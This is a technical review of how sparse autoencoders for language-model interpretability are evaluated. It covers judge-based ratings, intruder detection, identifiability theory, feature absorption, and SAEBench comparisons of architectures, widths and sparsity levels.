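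The descriptions do carry information about when latents activate. Chen cut new windows of text at random positions and had a commercial model called Jev predict the activations of 49 latents. The predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when Jev had the right descriptions, and at 0.013 when Chen shuffled the descriptions among the latents. For an open model with 8 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019. So the tests detect a real effect, although their headline scores overstate it.

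### Ratings and the usual range of L0

Karvonen and colleagues write that the usual L0 range is 20 to 200 because earlier work found the most interpretable latents there. They credit this finding to Bricken and colleagues and the 2024 paper that introduced JumpReLU. In a post on their benchmark, they add that builders commonly use SAEs with a low L0 because these contain more latents that people can understand, and that latents that are active very often tend to be harder to interpret.

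If this account is right, ratings set the upper end of the range but probably not the lower end. If lowering L0 makes latents easier to describe, a builder who cared only about descriptions might go below 20. Builders probably stop there because reconstruction gets worse. The range is therefore a compromise between reconstruction, which is measured without labels, and human judgement. Nobody derived it from a count of the features a model uses at once. Bricken and colleagues had already relied on human judgement when they dropped their label-free criterion.

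Karvonen and colleagues now also reinforce the convention by advising anyone who tests a new design to train SAEs with an L0 from 20 to 200. Yet SAEs with values above 400 scored better on two of their own metrics, TPP and RAVEL.

### Finding the odd one out

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, object to written descriptions because writing them adds prompts and settings that can affect the score. They also object to the assumption that an interpretable latent must have a meaning someone can express in a few words. They call a latent interpretable if a person can intuitively tell the texts that activate it from those that don't.

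Their main test, intruder detection, does not use a description. In each round, the evaluator sees five short texts of 32 tokens. Four of them activate the latent with similar strength, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. The activating tokens are marked in the four texts, and random tokens are marked in the intruder so that it does not stand out. The evaluator must pick the intruder, and random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

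Paulo and Belrose tried this on four SAEs for a small language model, SmolLM2-135M, with themselves as the human evaluators. Across 56 latents, they found the intruder in 65% of rounds, and in 78% when the texts came from the latents' strongest activations. They were right more than 80% of the time for a third of the latents, and less than 30% of the time for about one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored somewhat lower than the humans, but its scores put the latents in much the same order (rank correlation 0.85).

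| Test | What the judge does | Score for guessing or a constant answer | Reported score | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench detection | Predicts which of 14 sequences activate the latent | 0.71 | 0.839 | 44% |
| Fuzzing on Neuronpedia | Decides whether marked tokens fit the description | 0.50 | 0.838 | 68% |
| Intruder detection by people | Picks the one text in five that does not activate the latent | 0.20 | 0.65 | 56% |

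The lowest raw score in the table is not the weakest result. Readers cannot use the shares to rank the SAEs either, because the researchers used different SAEs, language models and judges.

Intruder detection removes the written concept, but someone still has to decide which texts belong together, using only the similarities they notice. Paulo and Belrose treat human evaluation as the gold standard and accept a language model's judgement only as far as it agrees with people's. They found it reassuring that people mostly scored higher than the models, because it suggested that the models weren't using convoluted patterns that people cannot see. But relying on human judgement is a drawback for a builder who wants to choose an SAE without human concepts, because a latent with a real pattern that only a machine could detect would count as uninterpretable.

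They also tried a test without an evaluator. A small embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and a latent scores well if a new activating text lies closer to other activating texts than to inactive ones. The embedding model still learned what counts as similar from text that people wrote. The scores correlated at only 0.48 with the human results, compared with 0.84 for Claude's. Paulo and Belrose think this is partly because the embedding reflects the whole text and contains little information about which token activated the latent.

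### What a low rating can mean

A latent may get a low rating because the texts that activate it have nothing in common. In that case the SAE has probably failed to find a feature, and the low rating is deserved. But a latent may also get a low rating because the texts share something that the judge could not state briefly or could not see.

Chen mentions a 2024 finding by Voita and colleagues that some units in language models respond only to a token's position in the text. Suppose an SAE had a latent that was active only on the 50th to 60th tokens of every text. Its pattern would be perfectly regular, but a judge who saw only short excerpts, without position numbers, would find nothing in common between them. The latent would get a low rating because of how researchers prepared the excerpts.

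The judge's ability matters too. In intruder detection, the small model Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, and its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.64. A builder who used it alone would have concluded that most of the latents were close to meaningless.

Comparing a latent's description score with its intruder score would settle some cases. If evaluators find the intruder easily but no description scores well, the latent has a pattern that is hard to put into words. If both scores are low, the latent could still have a pattern that nobody recognised.

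Researchers can also rate a latent by changing it and seeing how the model's output changes. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues did this with intervention scoring, which rates how well someone can explain the effects of changing a latent. They report that it explains latents that other scoring methods miss. Such a latent might make the model more likely to close a bracket while being active on many tokens that seem unrelated. A judge who read only the activating texts would rate it poorly, even though it has a specific effect on the output.

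This is evidence that a latent can have a function without having a good description of when it is active. The evidence does not extend to latents whose function nobody can describe, because intervention scoring also depends on an explanation, in this case of the latent's effect. Nobody knows how common such latents are, and a method that rates explanations cannot measure this.

SAEBench's rating does not depend on a latent's effect. Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder, so that each latent kept its pattern of activity but got another latent's direction. The reconstruction no longer made sense, but the rating stayed at 0.790.

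A latent can also get a high rating even when its description leaves out information. If descriptions captured everything that matters about the latents, researchers could replace the latents' real activations with ones predicted from the descriptions, and the language model would work almost as well as before. Paulo and Belrose tried this in earlier work and reported mostly negative results.

### Whether an open vocabulary removes the dependence

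An advantage of ratings over sparse probing is that they don't depend on a particular list of concepts. The judge can describe a latent in any words, so nobody decides in advance to include professions and leave out Arabic. SAEBench also picks its 1,000 latents at random, so they can represent the rest of the SAE, which 35 hand-picked concepts cannot do.

Researchers want short descriptions, which limits this freedom. In one explanation on Neuronpedia, the language model repeated its instructions, which were to use between 3 and 20 words, give a single phrase or pattern, and not list tokens. For a latent that was active on words such as "Name", "author" and "Staff", its candidate descriptions included "structured list items", "identifiers and qualifiers" and "segment boundaries". All three are vague, and they describe quite different things. A list of tokens might have been more exact, but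 the instructions didn't allow one. SAEBench's instructions may differ, but any limit on length favours latents for which the language already has a short expression.

The test is also lenient towards descriptions that are too broad. EleutherAI, the research group to which Paulo and Belrose belong, warns that random counterexamples are a weak check on a description's precision. Suppose a latent is active only on Arabic poetry and the judge describes it as "Arabic text". Ten random sequences will probably contain no Arabic, so the judge will get all 14 predictions right. A latent that covers only an irregular part of a human category can therefore score as well as one that matches the category exactly. This makes the rating less strict than a probe for a labelled concept, but the latent must still fall within some category that the judge can name.

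SAEBench's choice of active sequences makes the test even easier, because two have the highest activation and the other two are sampled in a way that favours strong activations. Paulo and Belrose found that accuracy at spotting intruders was up to 20 percentage points lower among texts with weak activations. A latent can therefore get a good rating even if its meaning is clear only when it activates strongly.

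A builder can also test the defence by changing the judge. In intruder detection, the larger language models agreed closely about which latents were interpretable, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.91, so replacing one with another would probably not change the result much. But all of them learned from human text, so their agreement cannot show that the ratings are free of human concepts.

Chen, van der Ben and colleagues found in 2026 that the choice of text and which examples were sampled changed scores more than the SAE's architecture did. A slightly higher rating for one architecture is therefore worth rechecking with different texts before relying on it.

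## What mathematics says about learning features without labels

If the training objective had a single best solution, and that solution was the model's own features, builders could find those features by training an SAE to minimize the loss, without labels or judges. Mathematicians have proved that something like this works under certain conditions. Language models probably violate several of these conditions, and when one feature always occurs with another, the loss can be lower for the wrong features than for the right ones.

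### When sparsity is enough

The problem that an SAE has to solve is older than SAEs and has the name sparse dictionary learning. The dictionary is the set of unknown directions, and the solver must also find the weight of each direction in each vector. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, proved that the data almost certainly allow only one answer under these conditions:

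- There are exactly as many directions as dimensions, and no direction is a combination of the others.
- The vectors are exact sums, without noise.
- Each direction is active at random, independently of the others and not too often.
- The weights are random and as likely to be negative as positive.
- The number of vectors is at least a constant times n log n, where n is the number of dimensions.

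Any other dictionary that fits the data at least as sparsely then contains the same directions, though their order and lengths may differ. The proof works because latents that mix features are less sparse. Suppose two features are each active on 5% of tokens, independently. A latent that mixes them is active whenever either one is, so it is active on 9.75% of tokens (0.05 + 0.05 − 0.0025). The unmixed dictionary is therefore the sparsest, and finding it takes no labels. People need concepts only if they want to name the directions afterwards.

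A unique answer can still be hard to find. Spielman and colleagues gave an algorithm that finds it from roughly n² log² n vectors with n entries each, if on average at most about √n directions are active in a vector. For the layer of 512 neurons that Bricken and colleagues studied, this means about 23 active directions and ten million vectors, up to constant factors that the theorem doesn't specify. Algorithms of this kind fail when many more directions are active at once.

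Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, studied an objective closer to that of an SAE, the sum of the weights' absolute values (the L1 norm). They also assumed that there are as many directions as dimensions and that the directions are fairly close to perpendicular. They proved that the true dictionary is then typically a local minimum, so no small change to it lowers this sum. Training that starts near the true dictionary should therefore reach it, but could end in another minimum if it starts elsewhere. In their two-dimensional experiments, there was usually no other minimum.

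Language models may break nearly all of these conditions. Both theorems assume no more directions than dimensions, which excludes superposition. Older guarantees cover superposition, but Spielman and colleagues note that they require k + 1 vectors for every possible combination of k active directions. With 1,000 directions and five active at a time, that is about 50 trillion vectors, whereas Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion. Real activations may also contain parts that are not sums of a few directions, and an SAE's strengths are never negative.

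The theorems also let the solver choose the best weights for each vector, whereas an SAE must compute them in a single step. This can matter even when the right directions are already known. Shi and colleagues report that the number of dimensions needed grows almost quadratically with the number of active features for a purely linear readout, but only slightly faster than linearly for a search for the sparsest solution. An SAE's encoder is a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity, so it fits neither case.

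If a condition fails, the proof no longer applies, but an SAE might still find the right features. When the independence condition fails, however, we can work out exactly what goes wrong.

### A dictionary that costs less than the true one

Features are not independent if one implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal" in an example from Karvonen and colleagues. Suppose a model represents "mammal" and "pig" by perpendicular directions m and p, both of length 1. "Mammal" is active on 10% of tokens and "pig" on 2%, always together with "mammal". Each has strength 1 when active. The activation is then m + p on tokens about pigs and m on tokens about other mammals.

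One SAE has separate latents for "mammal" and "pig". Another has absorbed "mammal" into its pig latent, so it has one latent for "pig, including mammal" and one for "mammal except pig". Both reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the second SAE needs fewer active latents because it represents a pig with one latent instead of two.

| SAE | Active on other mammals (8% of tokens) | Active on pigs (2% of tokens) | Average per token |
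|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 1 | 2 | 0.12 |
| Absorbed | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |

The L1 penalty adds up strengths instead of counting latents, so the saving is smaller. The vector m + p has length √2. Since builders hold each latent's direction to length 1, the absorbed pig latent needs a strength of √2 to reproduce it:

$$\text{separate: } 0.08 \cdot 1 + 0.02 \cdot 2 = 0.12$$

$$\text{absorbed: } 0.08 \cdot 1 + 0.02 \cdot \sqrt{2} \approx 0.108$$

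An ordinary ReLU encoder can produce this behaviour. The "mammal except pig" latent only has to measure the activation along m − p, which gives 1 for a cow and 1 − 1 = 0 for a pig. Mixing two features made a latent active more often in the proof by Spielman and colleagues, but subtracting "pig" from "mammal" makes it active less often. The latent is active on 8% of tokens instead of 10%, so the sparsest dictionary is no longer the true one.

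Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove this for any pair of perpendicular features in which one implies the other. Let r be the share of tokens with only the general feature, q the share with both, and δ the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. Their L1 cost is

$$r + q\,(2 - \delta)$$

which falls steadily as δ rises. They do not hold the latents' directions to a fixed length, so in the pig example their cost would fall from 0.12 to 0.10. With a fixed length of 1, the cost becomes

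$$r + q\left(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}\right)$$

This also falls all the way from δ = 0 to δ = 1, so the conclusion still holds. Because both SAEs reconstruct perfectly, the one with absorption has the lower loss for every penalty weight λ above zero. In this idealised case, a builder cannot prevent absorption by using more data, a better optimiser or a smaller penalty.

Chanin and colleagues also trained tiny SAEs on four made-up features. The SAE recovered all four when they were independent. When one feature could be active only alongside a second, more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature but still recovered the two unrelated ones. Even when the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time, the latent for the general feature dropped from a strength of 1 to 0.67 whenever both were present.

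The same pattern can occur in designs without an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues saw it in a BatchTopK SAE with k = 2 trained on 12 features. By their stated probabilities, an average of 2.14 features were active at once, more than the SAE's budget of two latents. Absorbing one feature into the other reduces the average number of latents needed to 1.90, which is within the budget.

### By what standard the cheaper dictionary is wrong

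An SAE with absorption reconstructs just as well as one without it and is sparser, so anyone who calls it wrong needs a standard other than the loss. One possible standard is human taxonomy. Biologists class pigs as mammals, so a latent for mammals should be active on pigs. By this standard, a builder who avoids absorption is choosing an SAE by human concepts. But people don't always categorize this way. In everyday English, "animal" often means any animal except a human, which has the same form as the absorbed latent's "mammal except pig".

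Another candidate is the model's own computation. Suppose later layers use the single direction m to predict that a creature has hair, for both pigs and cows. An SAE whose mammal latent does not activate on pigs then describes the model incorrectly, regardless of how biologists classify pigs. If the model handled pigs completely separately, the absorbed SAE might be more accurate. Researchers can test which is the case by changing the activation and measuring how the output changes.

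Chanin and colleagues ran such a test with first letters on Gemma-2-2B. They used an SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Its latent 6510 was active on most tokens that begin with S but silent on "short", where latent 1085, which responds to forms of the word "short", was active instead. The test had four steps:

1. Give the model a few examples of words with their first letters, then ask for the first letter of "short".
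2. Measure how much higher the model scores the correct letter than the average of the other 25.
3. Set each active latent on the token "short" to zero, one at a time, and measure the change.
4. Remove from latent 1085 only the part of its direction that lies along a "begins with S" probe, and repeat the measurement.

In step 3, latent 1085 had a far larger effect than any other latent, but in step 4 its effect almost disappeared. The cosine similarity between its direction and the probe was only 0.12, so the removed part was 0.12², or about 1.4%, of the direction's squared length. The other 98.6%, which presumably represents other properties of the word, had almost no effect on the spelling. This is good evidence that the model uses something close to the probe's direction to spell "short", and that the SAE had moved this direction into the wrong latent.

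We also need evidence that the same direction works for other words before we can conclude that the model has a single "begins with S" direction. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by switching off the main latent for the correct letter and switching on the one for another. This often worked in the best SAEs, but the answer changed completely for some tokens and not at all for others. We would expect this if other latents had absorbed the letter on some tokens, but it could also mean that the model does not spell all words the same way.

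This test gives absorption a meaning that does not depend on human taxonomy, but the procedure still relies on human concepts. The probe came from first-letter labels, and the researchers needed the concept of spelling to write the prompts. If a general feature had no name, nobody would know which direction to remove or which prompt to use. Chanin and colleagues also define a feature as "an idealized human-interpretable concept" that the model represents, so a feature must both make sense to humans and be present in the model.

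They also object to absorption on practical grounds. Someone who relied on a latent to detect bias or deception would miss the cases that another latent had absorbed. This objection would hold even if the model had no single direction for deception, because it depends on what people need the latent to detect.

### The extreme case of one latent per activation

An SAE with infinite width and an L0 of 1, the extreme case that Karvonen and colleagues describe, takes absorption as far as it can go. In the pig example, only two activations involve mammals, m and m + p, and the absorbed SAE has one latent for each. A builder could do the same for any finite collection of activations, without training, by taking a TopK SAE with k = 1 and giving it one latent per activation. Each latent's direction would be its activation scaled to length 1. No other latent could respond more strongly to that activation,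 so the SAE could always select the right one and reconstruct the activation exactly.

The L1 cost does not rule this out. If directions of length 1 add up exactly to an activation x, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|x\|_2 = \left\|\sum_i h_i d_i\right\|_2 \le \sum_i h_i$$

where h_i is the strength of latent i and d_i its direction (leaving out the decoder's offset). The cost on the right can never be less than the activation's length, and the SAE with one latent per activation reaches exactly that minimum. So with enough width, no SAE that reconstructs perfectly has a lower loss than one that has simply memorised the data.

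The limit on width prevents this. Even the widest SAE that Bricken and colleagues trained had only one latent for about every 60,000 activations, so it had to reuse latents. Width therefore affects what kind of solution training finds, as well as how many features the SAE has room for.

A builder can detect without labels that a finite SAE has memorised its training data, because it will reconstruct new activations badly. This check fails for an infinitely wide SAE that already has a latent for every possible activation. To reject such an SAE, the builder must require explanations to use a limited number of reusable parts, a requirement that description length makes precise. This is a human assumption, but it doesn't require the parts to match human concepts.

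### The impossibility theorem for disentanglement

Before SAEs became popular, researchers working on images had a similar goal, which they called disentanglement. They assumed that a few independent factors, such as an object's shape, size and position, generate an image. They hoped a network could learn these factors from unlabelled images, so that each number in its representation would change only when one particular factor changed.

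Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that no method can recover the independent factors behind unlabeled images without further assumptions. For any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many other sets produce exactly the same images, and each factor in those sets depends on all of the original ones. The images alone therefore cannot determine which set is the true one.

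The simplest case has two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, that both follow a standard normal distribution:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The new factors u₁ and u₂ are also independent and standard normal. If z₁ is size and z₂ is brightness, each new factor mixes the two, and the data give no reason to prefer size and brightness over the mixtures.

The theorem does not rule out SAEs finding a model's features without labels. Locatello and colleagues allow any function to turn the factors into an image, whereas SAEs rely on features adding up linearly and rarely being active. A feature that is exactly zero on most tokens also has no probability density, so the theorem does not cover it. If we mixed two sparse features as above, the mixtures would be active almost twice as often, so a method that looks for sparsity could distinguish them from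 the original features. Locatello and colleagues also mention that recovery is possible for linear mixtures of independent, non-Gaussian signals.

Their more general conclusion, that a method needs assumptions and these must match the data, does apply to SAEs. SAEs rely on the assumption of sparsity, which can cause absorption when it conflicts with the structure of the features.

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether people can choose a good model without labels. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six settings of the main hyperparameter and 50 random seeds on each of seven image datasets. They scored the models against the known factors. The method explained only 37% of the variation in scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed.

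Label-free scores such as reconstruction error had no consistent relationship with disentanglement. Choosing settings on a labelled dataset and then using them elsewhere did not help much. The chosen settings did at least as well as a random model 80.7% of the time when only the seed changed, 62.6% with a different metric, 59.3% with a different dataset, and 54.9% when both the metric and dataset changed. Locatello and colleagues concluded that choosing models without labels remains unsolved. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a later version of the work, adds that the metrics sometimes differ in what they count as disentangled.

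SAE builders face a similar problem when they choose settings using a few labelled concepts and hope the same settings suit the unlabelled features. The percentages do not apply to SAEs, because the disentanglement models had ten latents each, learned from simple images and used a different loss. SAE builders also have the advantage of being able to intervene on the language model. Removing a direction from an activation can show whether the model uses it, whereas a collection of images cannot show whether the true factors are size and brightness or mixtures of the two.

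### What each architecture assumes about shape

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each SAE architecture assumes something about how features are arranged in activation space, in addition to assuming sparsity. Each latent is active in some region of that space, and the encoder determines which regions are possible. For a latent to respond to one feature and nothing else, its region must fit the activations that have the feature.

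In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, a latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a feature only if a flat boundary separates that feature from everything else. In a TopK SAE, the region where a latent is active also depends on how strong the other latents are, so it can have a more complicated shape. TopK instead relies on the assumptions that features differ in angle and that, because k is fixed, they all need the same number of latents.

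Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial clusters of points. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU isolated a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, with an F1 score of 1. For a cluster closer to the origin that no flat boundary could separate, their scores were at most 0.5. In another test, five clusters occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only if k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions, while ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

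Both difficulties may arise in language models. Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, and represent truth along a single direction. They designed an SAE called SpaDE, in which each latent has a location in activation space and the latents closest to an activation become active. SpaDE isolated both clusters in the two-dimensional test perfectly. But it assumes that distance separates features, and they do not claim that it is the best design overall. They also studied only features that exclude each other, so their results do not cover pairs such as "pig" and "mammal".

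*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes another such choice. An SAE can treat a feature such as the circle of weekdays as a set of directions, with a fixed group of latents that together cover the whole circle. A method can also treat the feature as a set of points, with latents placed at landmarks around the circle. A judge would probably find the landmark latents easier to describe, since one might be active only for Tuesday, while a latent in the group of directions might be partly active for several days. Ratings could therefore favour one geometry over the other even if both reconstruct the circle equally well.

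Assuming that features have a particular geometry doesn't require assuming that they match human concepts. A flat boundary, a circle or a cluster can represent a familiar category such as mammals, or a feature that nobody has a name for. In principle, someone building a sparse autoencoder could choose the geometry from measurements of the activations, without knowing what any feature means.

Much of the evidence about the shape of features concerns features with names, such as weekdays and truth. When Hindupur and colleagues moved from artificial clusters to trained networks, they scored the SAEs on parts of speech in an artificial grammar and on ten classes of images, including French horns and petrol pumps. SpaDE's best latents matched every part of speech and some of the image classes perfectly. This supports SpaDE's geometry for those categories, but a model's unnamed features could have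 other shapes.

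## Comparisons on language models: how the preferred design changes with the metric

Theory can show what each design assumes about features, but not which assumptions suit a real language model, so builders train the designs on real activations and compare their scores. Karvonen and colleagues did this for seven architectures at three widths, with six target L0 values from 20 to 640. The seven were the six common designs and p-anneal, a ReLU variant with a different sparsity penalty. They trained every SAE for a given model on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so training data cannot explain the differences in their scores.

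The collection of more than 200 SAEs covers one middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of the much smaller Pythia-160M. It can include only about one SAE for each of the 252 combinations of model, architecture, width and sparsity, so it provides little evidence of how much a score would change if someone retrained the same design from different random weights.

On Gemma-2-2B, the best choice depended on the metric. A dash in the table means that Karvonen and colleagues describe no clear trend.

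| Metric | Class | Architecture | Effect of greater width | Best L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Label-free | BatchTopK best at low L0, ReLU worst | Better | High |
| Automated interpretability | Judge-based | – | Better | Often low |
| Absorption | Label-based | Matryoshka best, ReLU worst | Worse, but only slightly for Matryoshka | High |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | Label-based | Matryoshka best in the usual L0 range, ReLU best above 200 | Little difference | Middle |
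| SCR | Label-based | Matryoshka best, ReLU worst | Worse for most designs, better for Matryoshka | Middle |
| TPP | Label-based | Matryoshka best, ReLU worst | Worse for most designs | Above 400 |
| RAVEL | Label-based | Matryoshka best, ReLU worst | – | Above 400 |
| Unlearning | Label-based | ReLU about level with the others | – | – |

### The Matryoshka loss

A Matryoshka SAE keeps its latents in a fixed order. Its loss adds up several reconstruction errors, one for the full list of latents and one for each of several shorter lists that start at the beginning:

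$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{w \in \{w_1,\, w_2,\, \ldots,\, m\}} \Big\| x - \Big( b_D + \sum_{i \le w} h_i d_i \Big) \Big\|_2^2$$

Here h_i is the strength of latent i, d_i is its direction, and m is the full width. In one version Chanin trained, the lists are the first 2,048 latents, the first 8,192, and all 32,768. The BatchTopK rule keeps the latents sparse.

The earlier example of mammals (10% of tokens) and pigs (2%) shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the short list has room for one latent, the full list has room for two, and the SAE is allowed to use both latents on a pig token.

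If the short list contains a latent for all mammals, it reconstructs cows exactly and misses only the "pig" part of a pig, which gives a squared error of 1 on 2% of tokens, or 0.02 on average. If it instead contains the absorbed latent for "mammal except pig", that latent does not activate on pigs, so the short list misses the whole activation and the squared error is 2 on 2% of tokens, or 0.04 on average. The full list reconstructs everything in both cases, so the SAE without absorption has the lower loss.

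This loss can still mix the two features. Tilting the mammal latent's direction about 7 degrees towards "pig" lowers the total error from 0.02 to about 0.0175, because the short list then recovers more of each pig and adds only a small error on cows. The SAE with the lowest loss therefore has a mammal latent that points slightly too far towards "pig".

The nesting also worsens reconstruction. An ordinary BatchTopK SAE minimises only the error of the full list, so a Matryoshka SAE with the same width and sparsity can reconstruct better only if the ordinary SAE's training fails to find the minimum. A builder who judged SAEs purely by reconstruction would have no reason to choose a Matryoshka SAE.

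### Architecture

The results match this expectation. When L0 was below 100, the ranking on loss recovered, from best to worst, was BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-anneal and ReLU. When L0 was between 100 and 500, most designs nearly tied, and only p-anneal and ReLU were still clearly behind.

Karvonen and colleagues found Matryoshka best on five of their eight metrics, especially at an L0 between 40 and 200. All five need labelled concepts. They report that hierarchical designs lead by 30% to 40% on absorption and SCR. A builder who looks only at reconstruction would therefore choose BatchTopK, while one who looks at labelled concepts would choose Matryoshka.

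Matryoshka's five wins are weaker evidence than five independent results would be, because SCR, TPP and much of sparse probing use the same biographies and product reviews, and absorption is the fault that nesting reduces. But the wins cover professions, first letters and facts about cities, so they are unlikely to all result from one odd list of concepts.

ReLU came last on loss recovered, absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. Yet among the SAEs with about 65,000 latents, ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 had the best scores on one-latent probing. Someone who used only that metric would have chosen ReLU, the original 2023 design, at a sparsity outside the usual range. The lead may be small, because one-latent probing scores for all the SAEs fell within a narrow band. The order of two middling designs also depended on the metric, with p-anneal consistently scoring better than Gated on absorption and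 worse on loss recovered.

### Hierarchies without a list of concepts

The absorption score in SAEBench depends on first letters, so it cannot show whether nesting helps with features that nobody has labelled. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested this on image SAEs in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, using a measure other than a human taxonomy.

For most designs, they build the hierarchy from the SAE's own behaviour. They link a general latent, the parent, to a specific one, the child, if the parent is usually active when the child is. They then score the links by how the latents activate together and by how similar an image encoder finds the pictures that activate them. One score is simply

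$$P(\text{parent active} \mid \text{child active})$$

For "mammal" and "pig", this probability is 1 if the SAE has separate latents and 0 if the pig latent has absorbed "mammal".

Human ideas still influenced the test. Grandien and colleagues took some of their requirements from research on taxonomies, and one requirement is that people can understand each latent. They also checked the scores for hierarchy structure against ImageNet-1k, a set of image classes that people arranged in a hierarchy.

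They compared two kinds of Matryoshka SAE with an ordinary TopK SAE and several other designs. One kind nests the widths, as in the loss above, and the other nests the sparsity levels. Both generally had better joint-activity scores than TopK. But the SAE with nested widths learned mostly general latents, and its parent latents were hardly more general than their children. The SAE with nested sparsity levels had about 1,150 latents at the third level of the hierarchy or deeper, compared with about 80 for TopK and 2 for nested widths.

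This is some evidence that nesting reduces absorption for features beyond the alphabet, but it is weaker than it looks because the average score covers only linked pairs, and a fully absorbed pair never gets a link. Grandien and colleagues also found a milder problem that nesting did not fix. Even when parent and child were both active, the parent tended to activate more weakly when the child activated more strongly.

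One of their examples shows how human language can influence an SAE's latents without any labels. In an SAE for CLIP, an image encoder trained on pictures with captions, a single general latent covered pictures of swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. These pictures have little in common, but English uses the word "pool" for them.

### Width

In every architecture, wider SAEs reconstructed activations better and got better ratings from the language-model judge, but absorption and SCR mostly got worse. The same happened, and TPP also got worse, when Karvonen and colleagues compared Gemma Scope SAEs with widths from about 16,000 to 1 million latents on several layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

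Their explanation is feature splitting, in which a wider SAE replaces one general latent with several specific ones. They also considered a simpler explanation for SCR, that the test removes a fixed number of latents, which is a smaller share of a wider SAE. But when they varied that number from 5 to 500, most of the designs without nesting still did worse at the greater width. ReLU improved, although its scores were the lowest overall.

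SAEs of every width were trained on the same amount of data. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that wider SAEs may need longer training, so some of the differences may reflect incomplete training.

Most of these results exist only as plots, but Chanin gives exact scores for two Gemma Scope SAEs on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. Each score is the average of five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

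| Metric | About 16,000 latents | About 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.820 (0.003) | 0.839 (0.004) |
| One-latent probing, SAEBench's first version | 0.756 (0.004) | 0.722 (0.009) |
| One-latent probing, 113 tasks | 0.763 (0.001) | 0.763 (0.001) |
| RAVEL | 0.696 (0.003) | 0.706 (0.001) |
| SCR, 20 latents removed | 0.363 (0.011) | 0.263 (0.008) |
| TPP, 20 latents removed | 0.069 (0.021) | 0.045 (0.016) |

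The wider SAE does better on automated interpretability and RAVEL, and the narrower one does clearly better on SCR. The gap on TPP is small enough to be noise. The two SAEs may also differ in sparsity, so width may not be the only cause.

The two rows for one-latent probing come closest to a direct test of whether the result depends on the concept list. With SAEBench's first list, the narrower SAE, which has 16,000 latents, scores 0.034 higher, several times the spread between runs. With the longer list of 113 tasks, the two SAEs tie, so a builder would no longer have a reason to prefer the narrower one.

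The two versions also fit their classifiers differently, so the list may not be the only reason for the change. When the classifier can use five latents, the narrower SAE is ahead on both lists, but only by 0.019 and 0.006. The gap on the first list shrinks, which fits the splitting explanation, since a classifier with five latents can combine the parts of a split concept.

### Sparsity

Karvonen and colleagues conclude that no single L0 is best for every task and recommend 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise. They chose this range by looking at how each metric changed with L0 and judging where most scores were acceptable, not by using a formula. They reject a single combined score because the weights given to the metrics would be arbitrary.

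Counting metrics would favor a higher L0 range than the recommended one. Loss recovered, absorption, TPP and RAVEL all improve as L0 rises, and TPP and RAVEL scores are best above 400. Automated interpretability, sparse probing and SCR favor a lower L0, and all three need a judge or labels. Reconstruction alone gives no reason to stop at 150, so the upper end of the recommended range depends on human concepts.

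Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a very low L0 forces an SAE to combine several concepts in one latent, which would explain the results on TPP and RAVEL. But SCR measures something very similar to TPP, and its scores do not improve in the same way.

Whether automated interpretability favors a low L0 may also depend on how the SAE is trained. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models and reports that a higher L0 improved reconstruction without much effect on the ratings of latents. The released SAEs go up to an L0 of 150, so this finding does not cover values above 400.

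They added a training penalty on latents that are active very often, and a strong version of it removed every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. They also found that latents active less often tend to get better ratings. If a high L0 lowers ratings mainly by producing latents that are very often active, a builder could penalise those latents directly and keep the higher L0.

This may also explain why greater width improves ratings. The average latent is active on a share of tokens equal to

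$$\frac{L_0}{m}$$

where m is the width. With an L0 of 80, that is 2% of tokens for an SAE with 4,096 latents and 0.12% for one with 65,536. Lowering L0 and raising the width both make latents rarer. The better ratings for sparse SAEs and for wide ones could therefore be a single effect, and part of it could come from SAEBench's test, which favours rare latents if the judge leans towards answering "none".

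### The same tests on a smaller model

On Pythia-160M, reconstruction followed the same trends as on Gemma-2-2B, but Matryoshka's advantage on SCR did not appear. Karvonen and colleagues attribute such differences to the fact that the smaller model represents the listed concepts less well.

If they are right, the label-based ranking depends on how well the model represents the concepts on the list. Matryoshka could be just as good at recovering Pythia's own features, and a test that uses labels such as "nurse" and "professor" would not show it. A builder could check this explanation by training classifiers on the raw activations of both models. If the classifiers for Pythia were almost as accurate as those for Gemma, the difference could not be explained by Pythia representing the concepts poorly.

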